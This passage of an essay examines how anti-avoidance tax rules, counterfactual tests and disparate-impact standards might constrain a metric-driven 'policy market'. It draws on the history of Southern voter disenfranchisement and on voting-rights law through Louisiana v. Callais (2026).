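Other countries have enacted general anti-avoidance rules, which cancel the tax benefit of arrangements that satisfy specific tax rules but abuse them. Britain's rule, enacted in 2013, has two main requirements. It must be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangement, and the arrangement must be abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions.

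Lawyers call the second element the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if she accepts that other sensible people could think it reasonable. Parliament chose this high threshold to protect ordinary tax planning. The judge considers, among other things, whether the results fit the policy of the provisions, whether any steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the scheme is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority must first consult an advisory panel. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses can also face a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

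Australia's present rule against tax avoidance dates from 1981. It applies when there is a scheme, a tax benefit from the scheme, and a conclusion, based on eight listed factors, that someone took part in it for the sole or dominant purpose of getting the benefit. To establish a benefit, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the scheme. Some companies argued that the scheme had saved them no tax because they would otherwise have done nothing. They said the tax on a straightforward deal would have made it unattractive. Parliament amended the rule in 2013 so that the comparison must ignore the tax consequences.

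Canada's general anti-avoidance rule dates from 1988. A court asks whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer obtained it through an "avoidance transaction", and whether the result abused the purpose of the provisions used. Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024. The rule previously did not apply if a transaction's primary purpose was something other than tax, but now it can apply if tax was one of the main purposes. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse but does not prove it. Parliament also added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit and gave the government three extra years to reassess a taxpayer who did not disclose the transaction.

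### Do these rules reduce avoidance?

Court cases are a poor guide to how much avoidance these rules prevent, because deterred schemes never reach court. But they show that a severe penalty doesn't deter everybody. The Texas surgeon formed his second insurer in December 2016, more than a year after his nephew, a tax lawyer, warned him that such companies were likely to face closer scrutiny. Liberty Global's executives went ahead even though they knew the Treasury might close the gap retroactively. But the company first paid tax on almost $2 billion of the paper earnings and claimed it back later, which limited what it stood to lose.

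Comparing avoidance before and after a rule gives better evidence, but other changes often happen at the same time. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019) found that listed Chinese companies avoided less tax after China introduced a general anti-avoidance rule in 2008. China cut its main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25% in the same year, which also made avoidance less profitable. In Britain, official estimates of the revenue lost to avoidance fell in the years after 2013, but in 2014 the government also began demanding disputed tax from users of some schemes before their cases were decided. The evidence is consistent with general rules reducing avoidance, but it does not show by how much.

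### Why a purpose test fails in a policy market

All these tests depend partly on purpose. A tax judge can ask whether someone would have made a deal without the tax benefit, because most deals have another reason, such as making a profit or raising money. Even in tax, this question can be too broad. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* objects that many innocent economic decisions are tax-motivated in some way.

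In a policy market, a judge can't distinguish harmful proposals from others by asking whether a main purpose is to raise the metric. Every proposal has that purpose, because the market invites people to raise the metric and may pay them for doing so. The designer of the training program wants mean income to rise just as much as the landlord who proposes to withdraw services, so a judge who applied this test would strike down both proposals. In this respect, every proposal resembles a claim for the clean-energy credit, because the rules encourage people to seek the gain.

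The first American requirement, that an arrangement make a real change apart from the tax benefit, doesn't help against the withdrawal of water and buses either. Project Soy changed almost nothing except a tax bill, but the withdrawal changes a great deal, and those changes are the problem. A court would also find few contrived steps in it, because the city just stops paying for two services.

Purposive interpretation applies better to the list. A judge could read the ban on forced eviction in light of its purpose and hold that cutting off someone's water amounts to evicting her by force. But she would have difficulty applying the word "force" to a minimum flat size or the removal of a school. A test modeled on double reasonableness could cover more policies. The judge would ask whether anyone could reasonably regard the policy as a reasonable course of action in relation to the list. She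 would still need a way to decide what counts as abusing the list when every sponsor is openly trying to raise the metric.

### Counting the people who left

In Ramsay, the Lords decided that the company's loss was not the kind of loss the tax statute was about. Following that reasoning, a judge could instead ask whether the city's gain is the kind of gain the metric was meant to measure. The voters presumably chose mean income because they wanted people to earn more. When services stop, mean income rises although nobody earns more.

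A court could answer the question by recalculating the metric without the harm's contribution. This test extrapolates from the tax cases and is not an established legal rule. In the city, the court would count the displaced residents at their old incomes, as if they had stayed. After the withdrawal of services, the 91,000 remaining residents have a total income of $4.165 billion. The 9,000 who left used to earn $15,000 each, or $135 million together. Adding them back gives $4.3 billion for 100,000 people, a mean of $43,000, so none of the gain remains.

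| Policy | Forecast mean income | Mean with displaced residents counted | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of services | about $45,800 | $43,000 | none |
| Minimum flat size | about $45,600 | $43,000 | none |
| Removal of schools and clinics | about $45,400 | $43,000 | none |
| Training | $44,000 | $44,000 | $1,000 |

The council needed a separate ban for each method of making people leave. The counterfactual test rules out all of them, because it does not depend on the method. It also does not depend on what the sponsor intended or wrote in the minutes, so advisers could not get around it the way they tried to get around Ramsay.

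Medical researchers take a similar precaution, called intention-to-treat analysis. They count every patient assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped taking it. Otherwise, a drug could look effective only because the sickest patients had dropped out.

Whoever applies the test must still decide which harm to remove from the calculation. For the $20,000 buyout, recalculating gives $43,000 again, but that doesn't settle whether a voluntary departure is a harm. Sponsors would also argue about what would have happened without the policy, as Australian companies did. The landlord might claim that most of the 9,000 were about to leave anyway.

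### Where the counterfactual test misfires

The test can reject a good policy. Suppose the city helps 9,000 poorer residents find $30,000 jobs in a neighboring city, and they move there gladly. If the court counts them at their old incomes, mean income is still $43,000 and the policy appears to achieve nothing, although they have doubled their pay. Counting them at their new incomes would give $44,350, which is better than the training program's result. But the city would then have to trace everyone who left, and people who are unhappy about being driven out may be hard to find.

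The test can also approve a harmful policy. Suppose the city withdraws services and uses the savings to pay each of the 91,000 remaining residents $500 a year. When the court adds the displaced residents back at their old incomes, the mean is $43,455, which is $455 higher than under the status quo, so the policy passes even though the same 9,000 people have lost their homes. The test removes only gains that come from changing who is counted, and the payments are a real gain for those who receive them.

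Philosophers distinguish harming people as a means to an end from harming them as a side effect. The counterfactual test detects the first much better than the second. If the city closed polling stations in poor districts and spent the savings on training, any recalculation would still show the higher incomes, because the metric never depended on who could vote.

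## How did Southern states disenfranchise Black voters without naming race?

In a policy market, a proposal that evaded the prohibitions would itself become law, whereas taxpayers and banks look for gaps in laws that somebody else wrote. The closest precedent is the American South after the Civil War, where lawmakers worked around a constitutional ban on their own conduct. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, bars the United States and every state from denying or abridging a citizen's right to vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude".

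Black men continued to vote in large numbers for a generation. In 1888, Louisiana had 127,923 registered Black voters and 126,884 registered white voters. By 1910, it had only 730 registered Black voters. These figures come from *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), in which a federal district court reviewed the history of the state's voting laws. The Fifteenth Amendment had not changed, and the state's new voting rules did not mention race.

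### Taxes, tests and grandfathers

Eleven Southern states passed legal restrictions on voting between 1870 and 1910, according to *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012). One was the poll tax, a fixed charge that a man had to pay before he could register. It never exceeded $2 a year, but it often fell due six to nine months before the election, and he had to show the receipt. In some states, he also had to pay for every earlier year he had missed. At $1.50 a year, a sharecropper who had missed ten years owed $15, and sharecroppers received very little cash.

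Residency rules affected the same people. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to have lived in the state for two years and in their election district for one, but tenant farmers often moved to a new farm after the harvest.

Literacy tests usually required a man to read a section of the state or national constitution. Around 1900, about half of Black men of voting age in the South could not read, compared with about one white man in eight. A fairly administered test would have excluded Black men about four times as often as white men. But lawmakers did not want a fair test, because it would have let the other half of Black men vote and disqualified many white men.

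Mississippi used an "understanding" clause. A man who couldn't read could still register if he could understand or reasonably interpret a section of the constitution that the registrar read to him. The registrar chose the section and judged the answer, so he could pass an illiterate white man and fail a Black teacher.

Louisiana's constitutional convention of 1898 considered the understanding clause, rejected it as "based on fraud", and invented the grandfather clause. A new voter had to be able to read and write or own property assessed at $300. The clause exempted any man who had been entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1867, and his sons and grandsons. Hardly any Black man in Louisiana could vote on that date, so the clause exempted almost only white men without mentioning race.

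The convention's president, Ernest Kruttschnitt, told the delegates that they had wanted a constitution that gave all white men the vote and excluded everyone with any African ancestry, but had not been free to write one. He said the clause still let white men vote and stopped Black men from voting, and asked, "isn't that what we came here for?"

### Oklahoma changes the date

The grandfather clause Oklahoma adopted in 1910 required voters to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution, unless they or an ancestor had been entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1866, or had been living in a foreign country then. Graber and Whittington report in *American Constitutionalism* that as of 1900 only 57 of the territory's 55,684 Black residents met that standard.

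In *Guinn and Beal v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court held the clause void because it used conditions from before the Fifteenth Amendment to decide who could vote afterwards. The Court also said a literacy test by itself was lawful. The government's own lawyer had argued that a cutoff of 1871 would have avoided this fault, since the Amendment had by then removed the racial bars from state voting laws.

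Under Oklahoma's next law, anyone who had voted in 1914 kept the vote automatically. Other people who were qualified in 1916 had to register between April 30 and May 11, 1916, or lose the vote for life. The state had drawn up its 1914 rolls under the grandfather clause, so the people who kept the vote automatically were white, and most of those who had to register were Black. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), saying that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination".

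### Texas changes who does the excluding

Texas exploited a different limit of the Amendment, which restricts governments but not private associations. Democrats won almost every election in the state, so their primary usually decided who took office. In 1923, the legislature barred Black voters from Democratic primaries. The law named race, but it applied to a party's nominations, and a 1921 Supreme Court decision had raised doubts about whether a primary counted as an election.

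Lawrence Nixon, a Black doctor in El Paso, sued under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and won in *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927). Texas then let each party's executive committee decide who could vote in its primary, and the Democratic committee excluded Black voters. Nixon sued again and won in *Nixon v. Condon* (1932) because the committee got its power from the state. About three weeks later, the party's convention adopted the same exclusion on its own authority, and in *Grovey v. Townsend* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously accepted it as the decision of a private organization.

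The Court reversed itself in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944). According to Ferrell History's *Nixon v. Herndon*, the Court ruled that the party's discrimination was the state's because primaries were an integral part of choosing officials and Texas had delegated authority to the party. In Fort Bend County, a whites-only club called the Jaybird Democratic Association still excluded Black voters by holding its own vote before the primary. Its winners then usually ran unopposed. The club used no state ballots or money, but the Court ruled against it in *Terry v. Adams* (1953).

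| Device | Start | Ruling that ended it | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma's grandfather clause | 1910 | *Guinn*, 1915 | 5 |
| Oklahoma's twelve-day registration window | 1916 | *Lane*, 1939 | 23 |
| Texas law barring Black voters from primaries | 1923 | *Herndon*, 1927 | 4 |
| Exclusion by the party's committee | 1927 | *Condon*, 1932 | 5 |
| Exclusion by the party's convention | 1932 | *Smith*, 1944 | 12 |
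| Jaybird vote, in one county | 1889 | *Terry*, 1953 | 9 after *Smith* |

The last column somewhat overstates the exclusion, because some Black Oklahomans did register in the twelve days. It also omits earlier years when local Democrats in Texas excluded Black voters without any state law. But it shows how unequal the contest was. The Texas party replaced a rule in about three weeks, while the people it excluded took twelve years to get rid of the replacement. Every challenge came after the device was in use, so even a successful one didn't undo the elections already held.

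### Louisiana keeps a device in reserve

*Guinn* came too late to matter much in Louisiana. 64 Parishes, an encyclopedia of the state, notes that the grandfather clause had already achieved its purpose by 1915, and the number of registered voters of color kept falling, to 598 in 1922. But the ruling left a gap in the state constitution, and a new convention met in 1921 partly to fill it. Ruffin Pleasant, a former governor, suggested limiting the vote to people who had lived north of the twentieth parallel before Columbus reached America. The suffrage committee, which he chaired, turned that down and chose Mississippi's understanding clause, which Louisiana had rejected as fraudulent 23 years earlier.

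Registrars then hardly used it for three decades, because the white primary already made registration pointless for Black voters. After *Smith* ended the white primary, Black registration in Louisiana rose from 1,029 in 1944 to 161,410 in 1956. This increase is the best evidence in this history that banning one device can help even when others remain available.

Segregationist groups called Citizens' Councils responded to the increase by challenging Black voters already on the rolls, often for small mistakes on their application forms that registrars overlooked on white voters' forms. Voters who were removed had to register again, and registrars now required them to pass the interpretation test. Registrars could choose test passages from the U.S. Constitution or any of the 443 sections of the state constitution. According to the District Court, white applicants more often got sections they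 could answer with a stock phrase such as "freedom of speech", and some copied from sample answers. One registrar told a rejected Black applicant that the answer was right but not in the words she wanted.

The broad standards discussed earlier were meant to stop people from exploiting precise rules. In Louisiana, lawmakers used a vague law to get around the ban on disenfranchising Black voters, and it worked because their own officials applied it.

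### How large was the effect?

Louisiana made every voter register again after the 1898 constitution. The number of registered Black voters fell by 96%, from 130,344 in January 1897 to 5,320 in March 1900. White registration fell by 24%, from 164,088 to 125,437. In Mississippi, fewer than 9,000 of about 147,000 Black men of voting age were registered two years after the 1890 constitution. In Alabama, about 3,000 of 181,000 were registered soon after the 1901 constitution.

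Violence or a general decline in voting could also have caused the fall in registration, so Naidu compares neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, before and after one of the states adopted a poll tax or literacy test. These counties had similar crops, labor markets and racial attitudes, so a change on only one side is more likely to be due to the law. Each additional law reduced turnout by 8–12% in presidential elections, 10–15% in congressional elections and 20–22% in elections for governor. By the last estimate, a state that adopted both laws would lose roughly a third of its turnout for governor.

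Two checks support these results. Before a state adopted a law, turnout in presidential elections was not already falling faster on its side of the border. And when Naidu paired border counties with neighbors in their own state, as if those neighbors had no such law, he found no effect. He can't rule out that a state passed other laws at the same time that also reduced voting, although he tested the secret ballot and property requirements and found that they made no clear difference.

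Naidu's percentages are much smaller than the fall in Louisiana's Black registration, mainly because they cover both white and Black voters in all the border counties. Turnout fell more where the Black population was larger, as one would expect if the laws mostly stopped Black people from voting.

*Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) isolates the effect of Louisiana's understanding clause. Every parish (the state's name for a county) had the same clause, but only some used it. In those that did, Black registration dropped by nearly 30 percentage points, with little effect on white registration. The District Court found that in the 21 parishes where it had evidence that the clause was used, the number of registered Black voters fell from 25,361 to 10,351, and by the end of 1962 the rolls included 8.6% of Black adults and 66.1% of white adults. The clause may not account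 for the whole drop, because almost every parish that used it also purged its rolls or made everyone register again.

### What changed in 1965

The District Court struck down Louisiana's interpretation test in 1963, but the state had already introduced a new "citizenship" test. Congress ended this kind of replacement with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act suspended literacy, understanding and character tests in states and counties that used them and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. The suspension applied regardless of how a test was worded or why the state had adopted it. The attorney general could also send federal examiners to register voters, and the covered states needed federal approval before changing their voting rules.

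| State | Black adults registered before the Act | By 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% |

The suspension of literacy tests was not the only cause of these gains. Civil rights groups ran large registration drives in the same years, and the Twenty-fourth Amendment had abolished poll taxes in federal elections in 1964. The examiners also helped, because Black applicants no longer had to persuade a hostile local registrar. But literacy tests had been an obstacle to registration for so long that a 53-percentage-point rise in Mississippi is hard to imagine with the tests still in force.

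### Was the wording to blame?

The drafters of the Fifteenth Amendment knew it left the gap that Southern lawmakers later used. In 1869, the Senate passed a version that would also have prohibited discrimination in voting based on property and education, but Congress dropped those words before sending the Amendment to the states.

But the Fifteenth Amendment forbids states to deny or abridge the vote on account of race by any method, so it is closer to the broad standard the city lacked than to the city's list of prohibited methods. Judges in the 1890s could have used it against the understanding clause if they had been willing to ask what the clause was for.

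The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to Mississippi's voting provisions in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898). Henry Williams, a Black man convicted of murder by an all-white jury, pointed out that Mississippi drew its jurors from its voters and had written its constitution to stop Black men from voting. The Court's opinion repeated a statement by Mississippi's highest court that the state's constitutional convention had tried every permissible means of obstructing Black voters. The Court still ruled against Williams because the provisions did not mention race and he had shown only that officials could abuse them, not that they had.

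Five years later, Jackson Giles made the missing allegation. He sued for himself and more than 5,000 other Black residents of Montgomery County, Alabama, claiming that registrars had turned them away because of their race. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes assumed for the sake of argument that the whole registration system was a fraud on the Constitution, and reasoned that adding Giles to the rolls would then make the Court a party to the fraud. He also wrote that a court order would achieve little if most white people in the state were determined to stop Black people from voting, and that Giles should seek help from the political branches.

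Holmes assumed that Alabama was doing what the Amendment forbids and still refused to act, so a gap in the wording was not why Giles lost. In 1963, a federal court struck down a clause that Louisiana had borrowed from Mississippi, though the Amendment's wording had not changed since 1898. The later judges had far better evidence of how registrars behaved, and a civil rights statute let the federal government sue the state. Both advantages came from the federal government's decision to enforce the law.

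Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment suggests that better wording alone would not have protected Black voters. It says that a state which denies the vote to adult male citizens, except for rebellion or crime, must lose a proportionate share of its seats in the House of Representatives. It doesn't mention race, motive or method, so it covers a poll tax as well as an explicit ban. But Congress has never taken a seat from any state under it. Congress also rejected an 1890 bill to extend federal supervision of elections and repealed much of the existing enforcement law in 1894.

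Still, the Amendment's wording had some effect. If Kruttschnitt was telling the truth, without it Louisiana would have excluded Black voters by name and kept every white one. The state's indirect method took the vote from some 20,000 to 30,000 white men. The open racial ban in Texas also lasted only four years, while Oklahoma's registration window lasted 23. So the Amendment seems to have made discrimination less precise and open racial bans riskier, but the unwillingness of courts and Congress to act better explains why exclusion lasted so long.

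### Violence, fraud and hidden violations

The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the new laws mostly ratified an exclusion that white Southerners had already achieved by other means. Some evidence supports this. In 1873, a white attack at Colfax, Louisiana, killed 59 Black people by the District Court's count. In 1896, Louisiana's governor, Murphy Foster, ran for reelection on a white supremacist platform and won his largest majorities in the parishes with the most registered Black voters. Few of those voters can have chosen him freely, so someone either controlled their votes or fabricated them. The state's 1898 constitution therefore deprived fewer people of a free vote than the 130,344 Black voters on the rolls in 1897.

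Naidu's border comparison is evidence against the stronger version of Key's view, because turnout fell further when the laws took effect. The laws also made it easier and safer to exclude Black voters. Federal prosecutors had pursued election violence and fraud into the 1890s, but a clerk could legally refuse a man without a tax receipt.

Not all of these methods were loopholes. Killing voters and stuffing ballot boxes were crimes. A registrar who gave Black applicants harder questions because they were Black violated the Amendment under cover of a clause that looked neutral. Poll taxes and honestly administered literacy tests come closer to true loopholes, because courts accepted them even when everyone knew whom they would exclude.

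### When the harm is the purpose

Southern lawmakers wanted to stop Black people from voting, and many of them said so. The District Court later relied heavily on the speeches of 1898 as evidence of this intent. Lawmakers became more careful after *Guinn*. The suffrage committee of 1921 met in secret and kept no minutes because, as Pleasant explained, the members might discuss something they would not care to have preserved. A policy market may produce no such evidence, because a trader needs only a forecast that the policy will raise the metric.

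Such a forecast might well have favored disenfranchisement. In Naidu's border counties, disenfranchisement raised the value of an acre of farmland by about 3.5%, while the Black population fell by 4%. He estimates that landowners gained about 12%, and that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income, partly through worse schools. If a state had used farmland value as its metric, traders with no interest in race would have had reason to bid for a poll tax. The finding on land is less secure than the one on turnout, because the estimated effect was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero when Naidu included counties away from the borders.

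A policy that removes voters is also harder to repeal. In a futarchy, the people with the strongest reason to demand a better metric or a longer list of prohibitions would no longer be able to vote, and the remaining voters may not object. Gray and Jenkins (2024) point out that voters in several Southern states approved poll taxes and literacy tests in referendums. The city has a milder version of this problem, because the 9,000 people who left when it cut off their water no longer vote there.

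## Can a test of effects catch what a list of forbidden acts misses?

The Supreme Court accepted Mississippi's voting rules in 1898 because they did not mention race and Henry Williams had not shown that officials abused them. A court can also look beyond a measure's wording to its purpose or effects. Under an intent test, a measure is unlawful only if lawmakers adopted it to harm a protected group. Under a results test, also called a disparate impact test, a measure can be unlawful because it harms a protected group much more than others, even if lawmakers did not intend the harm.

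The city's withdrawal of water and buses would pass an intent test if an engineer proposed it only to save money. It would probably fail a results test no matter who proposed it, because all 9,000 people who left were poorer residents. American courts and Congress developed results tests for jobs and voting between 1971 and 1986. Judges and a president have since cut them back. The sharpest cut was to the voting test, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

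### Measuring an unequal effect

Suppose 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants pass an employer's test. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives 0.67. Under a guideline that federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of an unequal effect. To meet the guideline, at least 48% of the Black applicants would have to pass. An employer whose test falls below that ratio can still try to justify it. The agencies also made allowances for small numbers of applicants. If three of five white applicants and two of five Black applicants pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more Black applicant passing would have made the rates equal.

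The ratio depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the guideline, but the second group fails five times as often as the first.

Suppose the city adopted the four-fifths guideline for housing and compared the shares of richer and poorer residents who stay. When services stop, all the richer residents stay but only 11,000 of the 20,000 poorer ones do. The ratio is 0.55, so the policy fails. But a policy that drove out 4,000 poorer residents would have a ratio of exactly 0.8 and pass. It would also raise mean income to about $44,200, more than the training program's $44,000. Proposers would soon learn to aim for 4,000, much as banks learned to offer credit for 364 days. The guideline would still work better than the city's list of bans, because it would limit the harm from any one policy, whatever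 method the proposer chose.

### Results at work, intent under the Constitution

*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned a power station in North Carolina. Before 1965, the company employed Black workers only in its labor department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the departments that ran the plant. On the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company added two aptitude tests to the high school diploma it already required for the better-paid departments. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school.

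The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against the company, because it had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to the work. White employees who had met neither requirement were doing the same jobs well.

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court refused to read the same test into the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a verbal exam at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Court held that an unequal effect alone does not violate the guarantee of equal protection. Otherwise, it reasoned, judges might have to strike down many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on poor people and therefore on the average Black person. It left Congress to decide where a results test should apply.

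The Court explained what it meant by intent in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans first claim on government jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Court upheld the preference because lawmakers had adopted it in spite of the harm to women, not because of it. A policy market blurs this distinction. Its forecast for withdrawing services is high *because* poorer people will leave, but no trader has to want them to leave.

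### Congress chooses a results test for voting

In Mobile, Alabama, voters elected the three city commissioners citywide. Black residents made up about 35% of the population and had never elected a candidate of their choice. They sued, but the controlling opinion in *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980) held that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, like the Fifteenth Amendment, prohibited only intentional discrimination. According to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Callais*, private plaintiffs filed 60 such suits in the year before *Bolden* and 10 in the year after.

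Congress amended Section 2 in 1982 to cover any practice that "results in" a denial or abridgement of the vote on account of race. Some senators feared that this would entitle every group to seats in proportion to its numbers. Senator Bob Dole brokered a compromise under which a practice is unlawful if, considering all the circumstances, members of a racial group have less opportunity than other voters to take part in politics and elect representatives of their choice. The law also states that no group has a right to proportional representation.

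*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) turned this language into a procedure. People who challenge a district map first have to meet three conditions:

1. The minority group is large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district.
2. Its members tend to vote for the same candidates.
3. The majority votes together often enough that it usually defeats those candidates.

The court then considers everything else that bears on whether the political process is equally open, including the state's history of discrimination, racial appeals in campaigns, and its reasons for the map.

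Kagan illustrates the conditions with an imaginary state of six districts. The middle one is a circular county whose population is 90% Black, and the five around it are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a mostly white district. If the slices and districts are equal in size, Black residents go from 90% of one district to about 23% of every district. They can still vote, but their candidates lose everywhere. This meets the *Gingles* conditions without any inquiry into what the legislators were thinking, because the old circle shows that a reasonable district was possible and the voting patterns satisfy the other two conditions.

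### Arizona's ballots and an executive order

*Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021) weakened Section 2 for rules about how people cast their votes. Bomboy (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court’s Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* that one of the disputed Arizona rules made it illegal to collect and deliver other people's mail ballots. Under another, officials threw out ballots cast in the wrong precinct. Among people who voted on election day in 2016, about 1% of Black, Hispanic and Native American voters cast ballots in the wrong precinct, compared with about 0.5% of other voters.

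The six justices in the majority thought that a rule that works for at least 98% of voters is unlikely to make the system unequal. The three dissenters looked at failures and pointed out that minority voters were twice as likely to lose their votes. The four-fifths method compares success rates, which here gives a ratio of 0.995. The majority also told courts to weigh the size of the burden, the other ways to vote, the state's interests, and whether the rule was common in 1982. It said that a state need not prove that a milder rule would have failed. Kagan reports that no Section 2 suit has since succeeded against a restriction of this sort.

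In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to begin repealing the regulations that support them. That December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money. The order could not repeal the results test for employment, because Congress had written it into a statute in 1991. Workers can still sue under that statute, but most would have to do so without the help of government investigators.

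### What *Callais* requires

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. The state's 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six, and a federal court found that it probably violated Section 2. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district. The challengers had suggested putting it in the east of the state, but the legislature stretched it about 250 miles from Baton Rouge to Shreveport to protect three Republican incumbents, including the Speaker of the House. Another group of voters sued, arguing that the state had unconstitutionally sorted people by race.

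On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed, six to three. A state may sort voters by race only for a compelling reason. The Court held that complying with Section 2 can be such a reason, but that Section 2, correctly read, never required the second district. Under the new reading, a state is liable only if the evidence supports "a strong inference" that it intentionally drew its districts to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

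The Court said this does not require a finding of intentional discrimination. It imagined a state whose own criteria produce many possible maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejects them all and can give no legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive without examining individual legislators' thinking. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, calls the new standard more stringent and describes how it changes each step of *Gingles*.

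| What challengers must show | Before *Callais* | Since *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| A possible district | A reasonable map with another majority-minority district | The same, on a map drawn without using race that meets all the state's lawful aims as well as the state's own map does |
| Racial bloc voting | Different candidates preferred by minority and majority voters | A racial difference that party loyalty does not explain |
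| All the circumstances | Past and present discrimination and its effects | Mainly present-day intentional discrimination |

The first change matters most, because a state may lawfully aim to help a party. The Supreme Court decided in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear complaints that a map favors one party too much. Suppose the legislature in Kagan's example says it cut up the circle to get six safe Republican seats. Challengers must now offer a map with both six safe Republican seats and a majority-Black district. No such map exists, because Black residents there vote heavily for Democrats.

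### The majority's reasons and the dissent

Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion begins with Section 2's comparison between minority voters and "other members of the electorate". Any voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else lives in the district, so a Republican in a Democratic district has little chance, whatever his race. The majority therefore reads Section 2 as entitling minority voters only to the chance that any voter gets when a state applies its lawful criteria.

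The majority's constitutional reason is that the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only purposeful discrimination. Congress may pass laws to enforce the Amendment, but the majority thinks a ban on unequal effects alone would create a different right. It also objects to the remedy, because a state that draws districts by race assumes that people of the same race think alike, which the Constitution almost never allows.

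The majority adds that the country has changed since the Court decided *Gingles* in 1986. Black and white voters now turn out at similar rates. In *Gingles*, one party dominated the disputed area, so a split between Black and white voters could not be a split between parties. Race and party now often coincide, so people who cannot sue over a partisan map could bring the same complaint as a racial one. Computers have also made it easy to find a fairer map that meets the state's aims, if one exists.

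Kagan answers that Congress made the opposite choice in 1982. It had watched states pass neutral-looking rules for a century, and knew that officials can nearly always supply a neutral reason. She thinks the majority's baseline leaves the statute with no effect, because a state can choose lawful criteria that leave a minority group with no chance. A state doesn't even need a partisan aim, since it could say it wanted to protect an incumbent or keep an old district intact. She also objects that controlling for party removes the difference challengers need to show, because in most places Black and white voters express their different preferences by voting for different parties.

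On the Constitution, she cites decisions from 1980 and 2023 that let Congress ban unequal effects, partly because such a ban also catches hidden intent. *Gingles* already adjusted to changed conditions. Its requirements become harder to meet as neighborhoods mix and racial bloc voting declines, and the number of successful suits had fallen every decade.

The majority says it hasn't restored the intent test that Congress rejected, but it doesn't explain how its own test differs, since a challenger who can't rule out every lawful motive now loses under either one. The dissent doesn't address how heavily a state may rely on race when it draws a district to satisfy Section 2, though the second group of Louisiana voters had complained that the state relied on race too heavily.

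### What states have done since

Louisiana's legislature eliminated the second majority-Black district within a month (PBS News, *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district*, 2026). The Black share of the district's voting-age population fell from 53% to 25% (Los Angeles Times, *A Black community in Louisiana faces a future without a champion*, 2026), and its representative, Cleo Fields, decided not to run again. Tennessee also adopted a new map. Black voters in Georgia had won a redistricting case in 2023, but in August a federal appeals court sent it back for reconsideration (Rice, *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia*, 2026).

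An Alabama case tested how much evidence of intent the Supreme Court now requires. A panel of three federal judges had found that the state's 2023 map intentionally diluted Black votes. The Supreme Court told the panel to reconsider in light of *Callais*, and the panel reached the same conclusion "with great reluctance and dismay". On June 2, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let Alabama use the map anyway. The law professor Pamela Karlan, a critic of *Callais*, argues in *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) that appeals courts would normally have deferred to such a finding.

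Mississippi wrote the new defense into its law. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that the state's Supreme Court districts diluted Black votes. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* stopped the special elections that were due to follow. Soon after the November midterms, the legislature approved new districts. The bill states that they were drawn without reference to race and to help elect Republicans, according to *Mississippi lawmakers approve new state Supreme Court voting districts* (Associated Press, 2026). The statement may well be true, but it is as hard to check as the business purposes that tax advisers recorded after Ramsay.

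The immediate effect on Congress was smaller than many people expected. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) counts 60 Black members in the next House of Representatives, down from 63, and attributes part of the fall to ordinary retirements. Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat, held his redrawn seat in Alabama. Travis Crum, an election law scholar quoted in WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026), credits very high Black turnout, which he thinks the ruling provoked. He warns against judging the long-term effect from one election, since nobody knows whether that turnout will last. The ruling also did not cause all the new maps, as Trump had been urging Republican states to redraw their districts since 2025.

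### For and against results tests

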